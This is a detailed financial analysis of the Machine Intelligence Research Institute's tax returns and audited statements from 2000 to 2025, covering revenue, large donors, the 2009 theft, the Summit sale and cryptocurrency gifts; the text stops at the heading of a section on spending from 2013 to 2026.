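# The tax returns of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: revenue, donors and spending since 2000

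## What the returns show and how to read them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US charity, active since 2000, whose stated purpose is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. It was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013. For most of its history it did technical research on making such systems safe. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), it began scaling back that work in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards communications and governance research in 2023.

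Like other US charities, MIRI must publicly report its finances each year. Its return, Form 990, lists its income, spending, assets and leaders' pay, and goes to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS requires the full form from any charity that takes in at least $200,000 a year or owns assets worth at least $500,000. Charities below both limits may file the shorter Form 990-EZ, and those that normally take in $50,000 or less only need to send an electronic postcard. Private foundations of any size file a separate form, 990-PF.

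The returns are easiest to read on *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the nonprofit filings database of the US news organisation ProPublica. The page has documents from 2001 onwards, listed under MIRI's employer identification number, 58-2565917. It gives extracted figures only from 2010, so readers have to open the documents themselves for earlier years. Its data may also be missing amended returns. An older copy of *Transparency and Financials*, a page on MIRI's own site, lists returns for every year from 2000 to 2022.

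Outside accountants provide a check on these filings. The August 2026 copy of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists accountants' reviews for 2012 to 2015 and audits for 2016 to 2025. A review gives weaker assurance than an audit, in which the accountant tests the evidence behind the figures.

### Revenue, expenses and net assets

Revenue on Form 990 covers contributions (gifts and grants), fees and sales, interest and dividends, and gains or losses on assets sold during the year. For 2024, MIRI reported $595,907 in contributions, $619,340 in interest and dividends, $274,675 in gains on asset sales, and $44,991 from book sales, office sharing and other sources. Contributions were less than two-fifths of that year's revenue, so using total revenue to measure donors' support would overstate that support.

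Total revenue can also understate donations. A charity books a donated asset at its value on the day of the gift, and if it later sells the asset for less, the loss is subtracted from revenue. In 2021 MIRI received $25,771,321 in contributions but reported total revenue of $25,558,423, because it lost $495,133 on asset sales. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2014.

The form divides the year's expenses by purpose. Program expenses pay for the charity's actual work, which for MIRI means research and outreach, and the rest goes to management and fundraising. In 2024 program expenses were $5,007,867 out of $6,508,701, or 77%. The division is less certain than the total because many salaries serve more than one purpose, and MIRI's management allocates them using estimates of how staff spend their time.

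Net assets are what the charity owns minus what it owes. At the end of 2024 MIRI had assets of $16,493,789 and liabilities of $1,251,574, which left net assets of $15,242,215. MIRI could not spend all of this freely, because donors had restricted $6,251,692 and some assets, such as the right to use a leased office, were not money. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024 report $8,719,652 in financial assets available for general use within a year.

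### Why donors' names are missing

A charity reports its large donors on an attachment called Schedule B. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require charities to give the IRS these donors' names and addresses, but exempt both from public inspection. The amounts are public unless they would clearly identify the donor. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* confirms the exemption and notes that it does not cover private foundations. The copy of the 2024 return on MIRI's site goes straight from Schedule A to Schedule C, so it does not show even the amounts.

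Even the IRS may not see the full list of donors. A charity ordinarily has to name donors who give at least $5,000 in a year. If it gets at least a third of its support from the public, under a formula in the tax rules, the threshold is $5,000 or 2% of the year's contributions, whichever is greater. For MIRI, 2% of contributions was about $11,900 in 2024 and about $515,000 in 2021, so if it met the public support test in 2021, it could have left out a donor who gave half a million dollars.

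Schedule A, which is public, contains the test. It adds up five years of contributions, subtracts whatever each private donor gave beyond 2% of the charity's total support, and divides the remainder by that total support. For 2020 to 2024 MIRI counted $16,327,484 in contributions, subtracted $4,378,600 and arrived at 66.13%, well above the required third. This percentage is a poor measure of how far MIRI has depended on a few people, because the formula leaves out what the IRS calls "unusual grants". MIRI counted only $5,307,865 for 2021, about $20.5 million less than the contributions it reported for that year. The omitted money presumably consists of the large cryptocurrency gifts of 2021.

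The returns don't show who gave, so donors have to be identified from MIRI's announcements and the grant records of the foundations that supported it. MIRI also lists donors who have given at least $500,000 in total, naming most of them but not stating amounts. Three are listed as anonymous investors in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and grant databases are unlikely to identify them.

### The figures from 2010 to 2025

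The table uses ProPublica's figures from the returns for 2010 to 2024. The last row, for 2025, comes from MIRI's *Financial Statements* for that year, which follow somewhat different rules. Returns are usually due on 15 May for charities whose accounts follow the calendar year (IRS 2018), but extensions are common. MIRI signed its 2024 return on 7 November 2025, and on the same schedule it would sign its 2025 return in November 2026.

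| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 |
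| 2018 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 |
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 |
| 2020 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 |
| 2022 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 |
| 2023 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 |
| 2025 (audited statements, not Form 990) | $4,582,028 | $7,655,642 | $12,369,862 |

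From 2010 to 2024, MIRI took in about $65.5 million and spent about $53.1 million. It received 39% of that revenue in 2021. In the other fourteen years combined, it spent $6.3 million more than it received, mostly because of the deficits since 2022.

Net assets rose by $14.8 million between the end of 2010 and the end of 2024, but revenue less expenses for 2011 to 2024 comes to only $12.1 million. The remaining $2.7 million or so was added to net assets without being counted as revenue on a return. The 2024 accounts show how that happens.

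### Return and audit in 2024

MIRI's 2024 tax return and its audited statements for the same year give different figures for revenue and the deficit. The return shows revenue of $1,534,913 and a deficit of $4,973,788, while the audit shows revenue of $2,065,433 and a deficit of $4,415,687. Both show net assets of $15,242,215 at the end of the year, so no money is missing from either. They differ in what they count as revenue and expense.

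Most of the difference comes from shares that MIRI owned and did not sell, which rose in value by $558,102 during 2024. General accounting rules treat such an unrealised gain as income for the year. Form 990 leaves it out of revenue and adds it to net assets in a separate reconciliation later in the form. The gain accounts for the whole difference between the two deficits.

Revenue is $530,520 higher in the audit than on the return. This is less than the $558,101 in unrealised gains because the two documents treat investment managers' fees differently. MIRI paid $27,580 in these fees in 2024. The auditors subtracted them from investment income, whereas the return lists them as expenses. The audit therefore shows lower revenue and expenses by the same amount, which leaves the deficit unchanged. With the rounding MIRI used on the return, the revenue figures reconcile exactly: $1,534,913 plus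 $558,101 in unrealised gains, minus $27,581 in fees, equals $2,065,433.

The 2023 audit and tax return also differ because MIRI had free use of office space in Berkeley. The audit valued this at $224,584 and counted it as both a contribution and a cost, but Form 990 excludes donated facilities from revenue. Subtracting the free office space and an unrealised gain of $910,574 from the audited revenue of $2,974,646, then adding back $23,556 in fees, gives the $1,863,044 reported on the return.

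A bad year for markets can make audited revenue negative. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a machine extract of the 2022 return, gives audited revenue of minus $490,936, while the return itself reported $1,906,891. A machine extract is not enough to rely on alone, but this figure is consistent with the change in net assets. Subtracting the extract's audited expenses of $5,361,805 gives a loss of $5,852,741, exactly the amount by which net assets fell in 2022. Donors did not take money back, and the negative figure probably reflects a drop in the value of MIRI's investments.

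The 2025 revenue in the table includes $410,584 in unrealised gains on investments, and is net of $25,168 in fees and a $131,059 unrealised loss on cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency loss is included because from the start of 2025 MIRI applied a new accounting rule that values cryptocurrency at its current price. Without the gains, fees and loss, revenue on the basis of Form 990 would be roughly $4.3 million instead of $4.6 million, which is too small a difference to change the comparison with 2024. The change of rule also added $201,261 to opening net assets, so the 2025 figures do not follow directly from those for 2024.

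### Gifts for later years

Donors sometimes give money on condition that the charity spends it later. Both the tax return and the audit count the whole of such a time-restricted gift as revenue in the year the charity receives it, which distorts the year-by-year picture more than anything above. When the restriction ends, the money moves from net assets "with donor restrictions" to net assets "without donor restrictions", and total revenue does not change.

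Suppose a charity spends $1 million every year and raises $300,000 a year in ordinary gifts. In its first year a donor also gives it $2.1 million, to be spent in three equal parts of $700,000, one in each of the first three years. The charity can now pay its bills exactly. Its accounts look quite different:

- In year one, revenue is $2.4 million and expenses are $1 million, so the charity reports a surplus of $1.4 million.
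- In year two, revenue is $300,000 and expenses are again $1 million, and the charity reports a deficit of $700,000.
- In year three the same deficit recurs, and net assets reach zero.

In the second and third years, the charity spent what the donor had meant it to spend, but someone who read only those two returns would think its support had collapsed.

MIRI's accounts partly follow this pattern. MIRI held $8,585,297 in time-restricted money at the end of 2023 and $6,085,297 a year later, according to its audited statements. The $2.5 million difference had become available to spend, but neither the return nor the audit includes it in 2024 revenue. The total decline in donor-restricted funds accounts for $2,755,875 of that year's audited deficit of $4,415,687.

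The timing of old gifts explains well over half of the audited deficit, but the remaining $1,659,812 is a real shortfall. MIRI spent more than it had coming in, even counting every dollar whose restriction ended in 2024. The gap would have been larger without the unrealised gain on its shares.

In 2025 the effect was larger and in the opposite direction. The last of the time-restricted money became available, and MIRI's unrestricted funds grew by $2,982,768 from the year's activity while its restricted funds shrank by $6,056,382. Overall, MIRI spent $3,073,614 more than it took in, even though the unrestricted column alone shows a surplus of almost $3 million.

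## The Singularity Institute's returns, 2000 to 2012

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Georgia in July 2000. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after it became tax-exempt, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. Its first tax return gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", meaning one that would be safe and good for humanity.

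### Reinhart's reading of the early returns

*SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart 2011) is the fullest guide to the institute's early finances. Brandon Reinhart, who had no connection with the institute and had never given it money, went through its returns for 2002 to 2009 and posted the results on LessWrong, a web forum that the institute had founded. He had no data for 2000 or 2001. He copied the figures into a spreadsheet, worked out what each year's closing balance should have been, and compared that with the balances on the returns. He asked readers to correct him, and they found a serious mistake in his first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011). By the end he had decided to donate and said so openly, so his praise of the institute calls for more caution than his arithmetic.

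According to Reinhart, the institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. He found a trivial error in that year's return, which listed $32,445.76 instead of the correct sum, $32,450.41. The next return opened with the correct amount.

The second error was larger. The 2006 return listed $95,105 in savings at the start of the year, although the 2005 figures implied $165,284. Reinhart noticed that the 2005 return listed about $72,000 in program costs, close to the missing $70,179, and concluded that the institute had left most of these costs out of its main calculation. The two amounts don't match exactly, so his explanation is partly a guess, but he found that the later returns added up. If he is right, the 2005 return overstated the institute's savings by almost three-quarters.

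Reinhart found a surplus in every year except 2008, when the institute spent some of what it had saved in 2007. But the 2010 return implies that it had about $170,000 at the end of 2009, only $75,000 more than at the start of 2006. Its finances then grew quickly. The table covers the last three years, using ProPublica's figures. Its last row shows net assets divided by average monthly spending.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
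|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contributions | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 |
| Program revenue | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 |
| Gain on asset sales | $0 | $0 | $332,324 |
| Officers' pay | $201,200 | $293,547 | $239,592 |
| Other salaries | $0 | $27,083 | $188,729 |
| Net assets, in months of spending | 8.2 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

In 2011 Reinhart warned that the institute's assets would not cover a year of spending, and suggested that it build up enough reserves to do so. It still had not done this by the end of 2012. Its net assets had more than quadrupled in three years, but its spending had grown too.

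### A few large donors

A handful of people supplied most of the money, though Reinhart had expected to find many small donors. In 2007 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Their combined $323,000 made up most of the donations that year.

Charities can normally keep donors' names private, but the institute's 2009 return included details of major gifts from several earlier years. Reinhart took most of his donor figures from the returns, but he got the figure for Thiel's 2006 gift from a conversation with the institute. His list is incomplete and leaves out known gifts below $5,000.

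Thiel first supported the institute by matching up to $100,000 of other people's donations in a fundraiser that ran from December 2005 to February 2006. Donations rose sharply in 2006, which Reinhart attributed to new large donors. Timelines records support from Thiel and his foundation up to 2015, and MIRI lists the Thiel Foundation among the donors who have given at least $500,000 in total.

Some signs suggest that the institute came to depend less on one person. In the winter of 2010–11, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, offered to match donations up to $125,000. Two years later, eight people put up $115,000 for a similar fundraiser, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Thiel was not among them, though he could have given separately.

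### The Singularity Summit

The institute's other main source of income was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on artificial intelligence and other future technologies. The institute founded it in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Entry was free until 2008, when the institute began charging registration fees and taking sponsorship.

The 2009 return lists $194,686 from the Summit and $432,139 in gifts. Program revenue fell to $158,891 in 2010, then rose to $295,086 in 2012. Reinhart found that all program revenue up to the time he wrote came from the Summit. The 2011 and 2012 totals may include fees from other events, since the institute also ran rationality training camps.

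Contributions fell by 12% in 2011, but total revenue rose slightly because program revenue grew by $123,243.

It is harder to tell whether the Summit made a profit, because the returns count ticket and sponsorship income as revenue but record the costs separately among the year's expenses. Reinhart found that the 2007 event cost $101,577, which the institute had spread across several parts of the return. He wrote in his draft that the Summit roughly broke even. In the final version he credited it with a surplus in 2010, but he did not yet have that year's return.

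The Singularity Institute's staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", and the institute's 2011 strategic plan described it as "beginning to yield a profit". The conference probably paid for itself by then, but it can't have funded much of the institute's other work.

### The sale of the Summit

The 2012 return shows a gain of $332,324 on asset sales, a fifth of that year's revenue. The gain probably came from selling the institute's conference, the Summit, to Singularity University, a separate educational organisation. Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org, but did not disclose the price. The institute's December newsletter calls the deal an acquisition, and MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) calls it a sale.

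Neither the announcement nor the newsletters connect the sale to the figure on the return, but it is hard to see what else the institute could have sold for so much. It had $439,304 in total assets at the start of 2012 and earned $481 in investment income that year, so it can't have had a large portfolio of shares. It had reported no gains from asset sales in 2010 or 2011. However, the 2013 return shows an even larger gain, $365,806, in the year after the deal, which is a reason to be cautious about this inference.

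If the $332,324 came from selling the Summit, it was probably close to the sale price, because a charity usually records little or no value in its accounts for a conference it built up itself, which leaves little to subtract.

Revenue rose by 73% in 2012, but without the gain from the sale it would have risen by 38%, and the surplus of $319,847 would have been a deficit of $12,477. The institute said it would put most of the proceeds in a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", a group of researchers working on how to make advanced AI safe, rather than use them for running costs. The sale also meant giving up a regular source of income, and program revenue fell to $1,203 in 2013.

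### The theft of 2009

In November 2009 the institute discovered a theft. Its return for that year reports a loss of $118,803 from "misappropriation of assets, by a contractor". The loss equaled about 19% of that year's income from gifts and the Summit, and 70% of what the institute had left at the end of the year.

Amy Willey, an intern who had arrived in September, uncovered the theft, according to Timelines. The institute hired her as chief compliance officer in December, and she later became its chief operating officer and ran the Summit.

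The first press report gave a much smaller figure of $51,000. On 23 December 2009 the *Almanac*, a local newspaper, reported one arrest on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy in connection with that loss. The institute may have discovered further losses after the arrest, as one reader of Reinhart's draft supposed. Or the $51,000 may have covered only part of the case, since the institute later said that two people had taken the money.

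Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, gave that later account in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He described the two as former employees, whereas the return mentions a single contractor. In early 2012 the institute won stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms both sides have agreed) against both, requiring them to repay everything they had taken. By July it had recovered "several thousand dollars", a small fraction of the loss. ProPublica's figures list no "other revenue" from 2010 to 2012, so any repayments in those years don't appear there.

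The theft exposed weak controls. An outside accountant prepared the institute's returns, but nobody audited its books. After the theft, board members got online access to the bank accounts and began reviewing transactions at their monthly meetings. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the institute had also merged some of its accounts, and that at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked them regularly. The board's membership also changed, and by 2011 three of its five members were major recent donors.

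In the comments under Muehlhauser's reply, one person involved recalled that the board had expected donors to react badly to the theft but chose to report it anyway, partly because it felt it owed them honesty. The institute was also looking for a bookkeeper at the time to get its accounts in good enough order to audit.

### Pay, and how a return can mislead

In its early years the institute paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research. It noted in its returns that no public funds went into these grants, because he was also an officer. He received a salary from 2006. Leaving out the grants makes his earnings in the early years look much lower than they were.

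The 2009 return caused more confusion because the form presents the same spending twice, once by program and once by person. The return listed $95,550 in pay for Yudkowsky and $83,934 for a program that consisted largely of his writing. In his first draft, Reinhart added the two together, counting some of the money twice, and arrived at about $180,000. One donor called this "the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI". Yudkowsky pointed out that he had received only his normal salary, and Reinhart corrected the figure on the day he posted it.

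Yudkowsky thought even $95,550 overstated his annual pay. He said the institute's payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary on the last day of 2009, so the return covered thirteen months of pay. A colleague who joined later remembered hearing about the error.

The numbers support this explanation. An extra month would raise a year's pay by 8.3%, close to the 7.8% increase from 2008 to 2009 in Reinhart's draft. Thirteen equal payments totaling $95,550 would imply a normal salary of about $88,000, a little more than the $84,000 Yudkowsky said sounded right and the $80,000 staff gave GiveWell in February 2011. The 2010 return would be a better test, because Reinhart expected it to show a month less pay, but ProPublica's figures for that year give only the total for all officers.

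Salaries also understate how much the institute spent on supporting people. The 2010 return lists wages only for officers, but staff told GiveWell a few months later that a program for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. Fellows received room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. At that rate the program cost $180,000 a year, almost as much as the officers' pay in 2010.

### GiveWell's advice to donors

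People interested in the institute had been asking GiveWell whether to donate to it since at least 2010, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), criticised the institute's arguments about AI and its competence as an organisation. He was also concerned about the theft and how little the institute had said publicly about it.

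Karnofsky also thought that people who cared about the institute's mission would probably advance it more by withholding their money. He suggested that they put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which donors can recommend grants later, and wait for a better organisation to appear or for the institute to improve.

Muehlhauser had already agreed with much of the criticism of the institute's past competence, but he rejected this advice. He asked which charity would run such a fund, and noted that it would have no legal duty to follow the donors' wishes. He also argued that reforming the institute would be easier than building a replacement, because it already had donors, staff and experience. Cutting off its money would make reform harder, he said, since better management "costs money and is not exciting to donors".

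Contributions rose by 51% in 2012, to about $1 million, although Karnofsky's criticism may have kept them from rising further. This money was for all the institute's work, and it was still far less than the institute wanted. Muehlhauser estimated that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year.

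## Large gifts and cryptocurrency, 2013 to 2021

MIRI received $1.3 million in contributions in 2013 and $25.8 million in 2021. Most of the growth came from three donors: Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that works with the foundation Good Ventures; Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum; and an anonymous cryptocurrency investor.

The table lists ProPublica's figures for contributions and asset sales alongside the large gifts whose amounts are public. Ether (ETH) is Ethereum's currency, and MKR is another cryptocurrency token.

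| Year | Contributions | Gain or loss on asset sales | Large gifts of known amount |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $365,806 | |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | −$129,329 | |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $4,040 | |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $10,247 | Open Philanthropy, $500,000 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $19,165 | Anonymous, $1.01 million in ether |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $13,367 | |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $0 | |
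| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $4,115 | Open Philanthropy, about $7.7 million |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | −$495,133 | Anonymous, 3,001 MKR; Buterin, 1,050 ETH |

### Jed McCaleb and the asset sales of 2013 and 2014

MIRI lists Jed McCaleb, who developed the currency exchange systems Ripple and Stellar, as a large donor but does not give the dates or amounts of his gifts. Both systems have their own cryptocurrencies, so his support might explain MIRI's gain of $365,806 on asset sales in 2013 and its loss of $129,329 in 2014.

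The evidence is better for 2014. According to Siviq's extract of that year's return, MIRI sold "securities" for $871,600 that it had valued at $1,000,929. It began the year with $512,105 in "other securities" and ended it with $13,996. In 2021 MIRI apparently used the same line of the return for cryptocurrency. Intellispect, a website that republishes data from charities' returns, shows $126,637 on that line, and MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024) gives the same figure for the cryptocurrency it held a year later. If MIRI also used the line this way in 2014, it disposed of almost $500,000 in tokens that year. It must also have sold other assets, since its total sales were about twice as large.

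There is less evidence for 2013. MIRI might have sold donated tokens that had risen in value, or received a further payment for the Singularity Summit, which it had sold in December 2012. The $512,105 in "other securities" at the end of 2013 makes a token sale somewhat more likely. But nothing connects either year's sales to McCaleb by name.

In 2014 MIRI also switched from cash accounting, which counts income when the money arrives, to accrual accounting, which counts it when the charity becomes entitled to it. The switch produced an adjustment of $663,840, which MIRI had to spread over four years. It added the first part to net assets without counting it as revenue. If it treated the rest the same way, the adjustment explains about a quarter of the $2.7 million in net assets that never appeared as revenue between 2011 and 2024. The 2014 return also lists $14,316 recovered from a settlement,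 possibly a repayment from the 2009 theft.

### Open Philanthropy's first grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, equal to almost three-quarters of that year's increase in contributions. Open Philanthropy published a long explanation of the grant because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess. Holden Karnofsky, who had advised donors in 2012 not to give to MIRI, was by then Open Philanthropy's executive director and helped make the decision.

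MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers review them and commissioned reviews of most of them from eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, also spent about 100 hours studying the research. The work belonged to MIRI's Agent Foundations program, which studied highly theoretical questions about how a reliable AI system should reason, such as how to assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check.

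Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that this research had less potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI than other work it could fund. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

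MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence against its research, but donors would also have no easy way to judge that research.

Open Philanthropy still made the grant, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and MIRI had studied the subject for years when hardly anyone else did. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI the right values, and thought that funding MIRI would bring more researchers into the field. MIRI had recently started a second research program, closer to mainstream machine learning, which might turn out better. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

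Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about the research. It was also concerned that MIRI had little contact with academia and often communicated undiplomatically, which it believed had put some AI researchers off the subject. It thought there was a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, but said it was unlikely to continue for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

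### The ether gifts of 2017

Contributions rose by $3.57 million in 2017, to more than two and a half times the 2016 level. MIRI's 2021 announcement, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, describes two of the donors. An anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ether in 2017. Buterin had given more than $1 million by the time of the announcement, including "major support" for the 2017 fundraiser, but MIRI did not say how much of that total he gave in 2017. Even if he gave all of it that year, the two donors would account for only a little over half of the increase.

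MIRI has published two dates for the anonymous investor's $1.01 million gift. The announcement says the investor gave the money in 2017 and the MKR tokens in 2021. But MIRI's list of large donors dates this investor's gifts to 2018 and 2021, and credits a "different" anonymous Ethereum investor with a gift in 2017. The late-2024 copy of the list has the same dates.

The 2018 return supports the announcement. Siviq's extract shows only $208,943 in non-cash gifts that year, too little to include $1.01 million in ether. The list could still be right if MIRI recorded the ether as cash, or if the investor made another gift in 2018, but it is more likely that MIRI mixed up the dates of its two anonymous donors.

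### Open Philanthropy's later grants

Open Philanthropy continued to support MIRI. Its grants totaled more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. Subtracting the $500,000 grant in 2016 and one of about $7.7 million in 2020 leaves roughly $6.5 million in other grants. Open Philanthropy probably made most of these between 2017 and 2019, which would help explain why contributions stayed near $5 million a year after the ether gifts.

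Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant was about fifteen times the size of its first. It had made long-term support depend on a stronger case for MIRI's work, so it had presumably come to think better of that work or found other reasons to fund it. Other institutional funders had given much less by July 2022. Effective Altruism Funds had given more than $670,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund almost $900,000.

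MIRI can't have counted all of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant as revenue that year, because its contributions from all donors came to $7,629,217, slightly less than the grant alone. It probably counted part of the grant in 2021, which would make Open Philanthropy's support look smaller in 2020 and add to the peak that followed.

### The gifts of 2021

The anonymous investor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR in 2021. MKR holders can vote on how MakerDAO is run, an Ethereum project that issues a currency designed to keep a stable value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. Buterin then gave 1,050 ETH, worth $4,378,159, as a surprise. Together these amounts equal 77% of that year's contributions.

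Their share on the return was slightly higher, because MIRI recorded the MKR at its value on the day of the gift, not at the sale price. It has not published that value, but two calculations give the same answer:

- Schedule A of MIRI's 2024 return leaves out $20,463,456 of the contributions for 2021. Subtracting Buterin's gift leaves $16,085,297.
- The auditors' reports show $6,085,297 in time-restricted money at the end of 2024. By then MIRI had been free to spend $2.5 million of the MKR gift in each of four years. Adding back this $10 million gives $16,085,297.

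The match leaves little doubt about the value MIRI recorded, or that these two gifts were the "unusual grants" it left out of Schedule A. The rest can be divided up using Intellispect's figure of $20,584,938 for all non-cash gifts in 2021.

| Contributions in 2021 | Amount | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| MKR, at its value when given | $16,085,297 | 62.4% |
| Buterin's ether | $4,378,159 | 17.0% |
| Other non-cash gifts | $121,482 | 0.5% |
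| Cash gifts and grants | $5,186,383 | 20.1% |
| Total | $25,771,321 | 100% |

Without the two large gifts, contributions would have been $5.3 million, lower than in 2017, 2018 or 2020. Intellispect lists eleven grants to MIRI, totaling $669,612. The largest was $221,000 from the charity Founders Pledge for AI Impacts, a project whose money MIRI held separately. That leaves about $4.6 million, and the remainder of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant is the most likely source of much of it.

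### How the MKR gift became available

The investor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 from 2025. The table compares these terms with the time-restricted balance in MIRI's accounts. The 2021 balance is calculated from the value of the gift, and the other balances come from the auditors' reports.

| Year | Newly available under the terms | Time-restricted balance at year end |
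|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | $2,500,000 | $13,585,297 |
| 2022 | $2,500,000 | $11,085,297 |
| 2023 | $2,500,000 | $8,585,297 |
| 2024 | $2,500,000 | $6,085,297 |
| 2025 | $5,592,829 | $0 |

The balance at the end of 2024 was $492,468 more than the amount due in 2025, which is the difference between the recorded value of the MKR and what MIRI sold it for. MIRI evidently kept the full recorded value in its restricted funds and charged the loss on the sale to its unrestricted funds. From 2021 to 2024 its accounts therefore overstated restricted funds by about half a million dollars and understated unrestricted funds by the same amount. Total net assets were correct, and the discrepancy disappeared when the restriction ended.

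The $2.5 million a year was more than MIRI's total new contributions in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other restricted gifts became available in those years. In 2024 MIRI moved $3,066,425 out of restricted funds, of which $566,425 was unrelated to the MKR.

### Selling tokens or keeping them

MIRI sold most of its donated cryptocurrency in 2021. It recorded the MKR at about $5,360 per token and sold it for about $5,196, a loss of 3%. That loss accounts for all but $2,665 of the year's $495,133 loss on asset sales. MIRI must also have sold Buterin's ether, since it had only $126,637 in cryptocurrency on its books at the end of the year. It probably sold the ether for close to its recorded value, although gains on other sales could have offset a loss.

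MIRI may have been slower to sell its cryptocurrency after the gifts of 2017. Its net assets grew by $728,842 more than its surplus that year. In 2018 it reported an unrealised loss of $788,889, nearly a quarter of the roughly $3.4 million in investments it held at the start of the year. These swings are consistent with holding ether, but the returns don't show which investments caused them.

MIRI did keep its lumens, the currency of Stellar. At the end of 2025 it still had 979,542, which it had originally recorded at $126,085, or about 13 cents each. Under the accounting rules it followed until the end of 2024, it could lower the recorded value if the price fell but could not raise it if the price rose. When MIRI began using current prices at the start of 2025, the lumens were worth roughly $327,000, a large gain that its earlier accounts had not shown. By the end of the year their value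 had fallen to $196,383, erasing almost two-thirds of that gain.

A similar fall in the price of MKR would have cost MIRI millions of dollars. By selling, MIRI gave up any later price rise but secured money it would need for salaries.

### Dependence on a few donors

MIRI had received gifts from 4,488 donors by late 2024, but a few of them gave most of the money. From 2013 to 2021 it received $55.7 million in contributions, of which Open Philanthropy, Buterin and the MKR investor gave about $37 million, or two-thirds. This estimate assumes that Buterin made his earlier gifts in the same period and that MIRI had counted nearly all of Open Philanthropy's grants by 2021.

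The public-support percentage on Schedule A barely reflects this. It was 55.83% for the five years to 2014, 66.58% for the five years to 2018 and 66.13% for the five years to 2024. The 2014 figure is probably too low, because the calculation includes $1,000,268 in investment income for 2012, while that year's return reported only $481, plus a $332,324 gain on asset sales. Using $481 instead would have raised the percentage to as much as 66.5%.

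The 2018 percentage is the most informative because MIRI did not exclude any unusual grants. The formula counted at most about $336,000 from each private donor over five years and subtracted the $5,284,643 in gifts above that limit. At least 32% of contributions from 2014 to 2018 therefore came from private donors who each gave more than $336,000.

The percentage for 2024 is much less useful, even apart from the two missing gifts. The cap does not apply to money from publicly supported charities, including those that manage donor-advised funds. If Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million had counted as a gift from one private donor, MIRI would have had to subtract about $7.3 million for that grant alone. It subtracted only $4,378,600 for all donors, so much of the grant must have counted as public support.

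The amount subtracted is also within $441 of the value of Buterin's ether. This may be a coincidence, or MIRI may have subtracted a gift that it had already left out.

If both missing gifts were included, public support for 2020 to 2024 would have been between about 35% and 46%, assuming the two donors gave little else in those years. MIRI would still have passed the test, but perhaps only narrowly. The two gifts and the 2020 grant made up about $28 million, or roughly three-quarters, of the $36.8 million in contributions MIRI reported for those five years.

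## Spending, pay and reserves from 2013 to 2026

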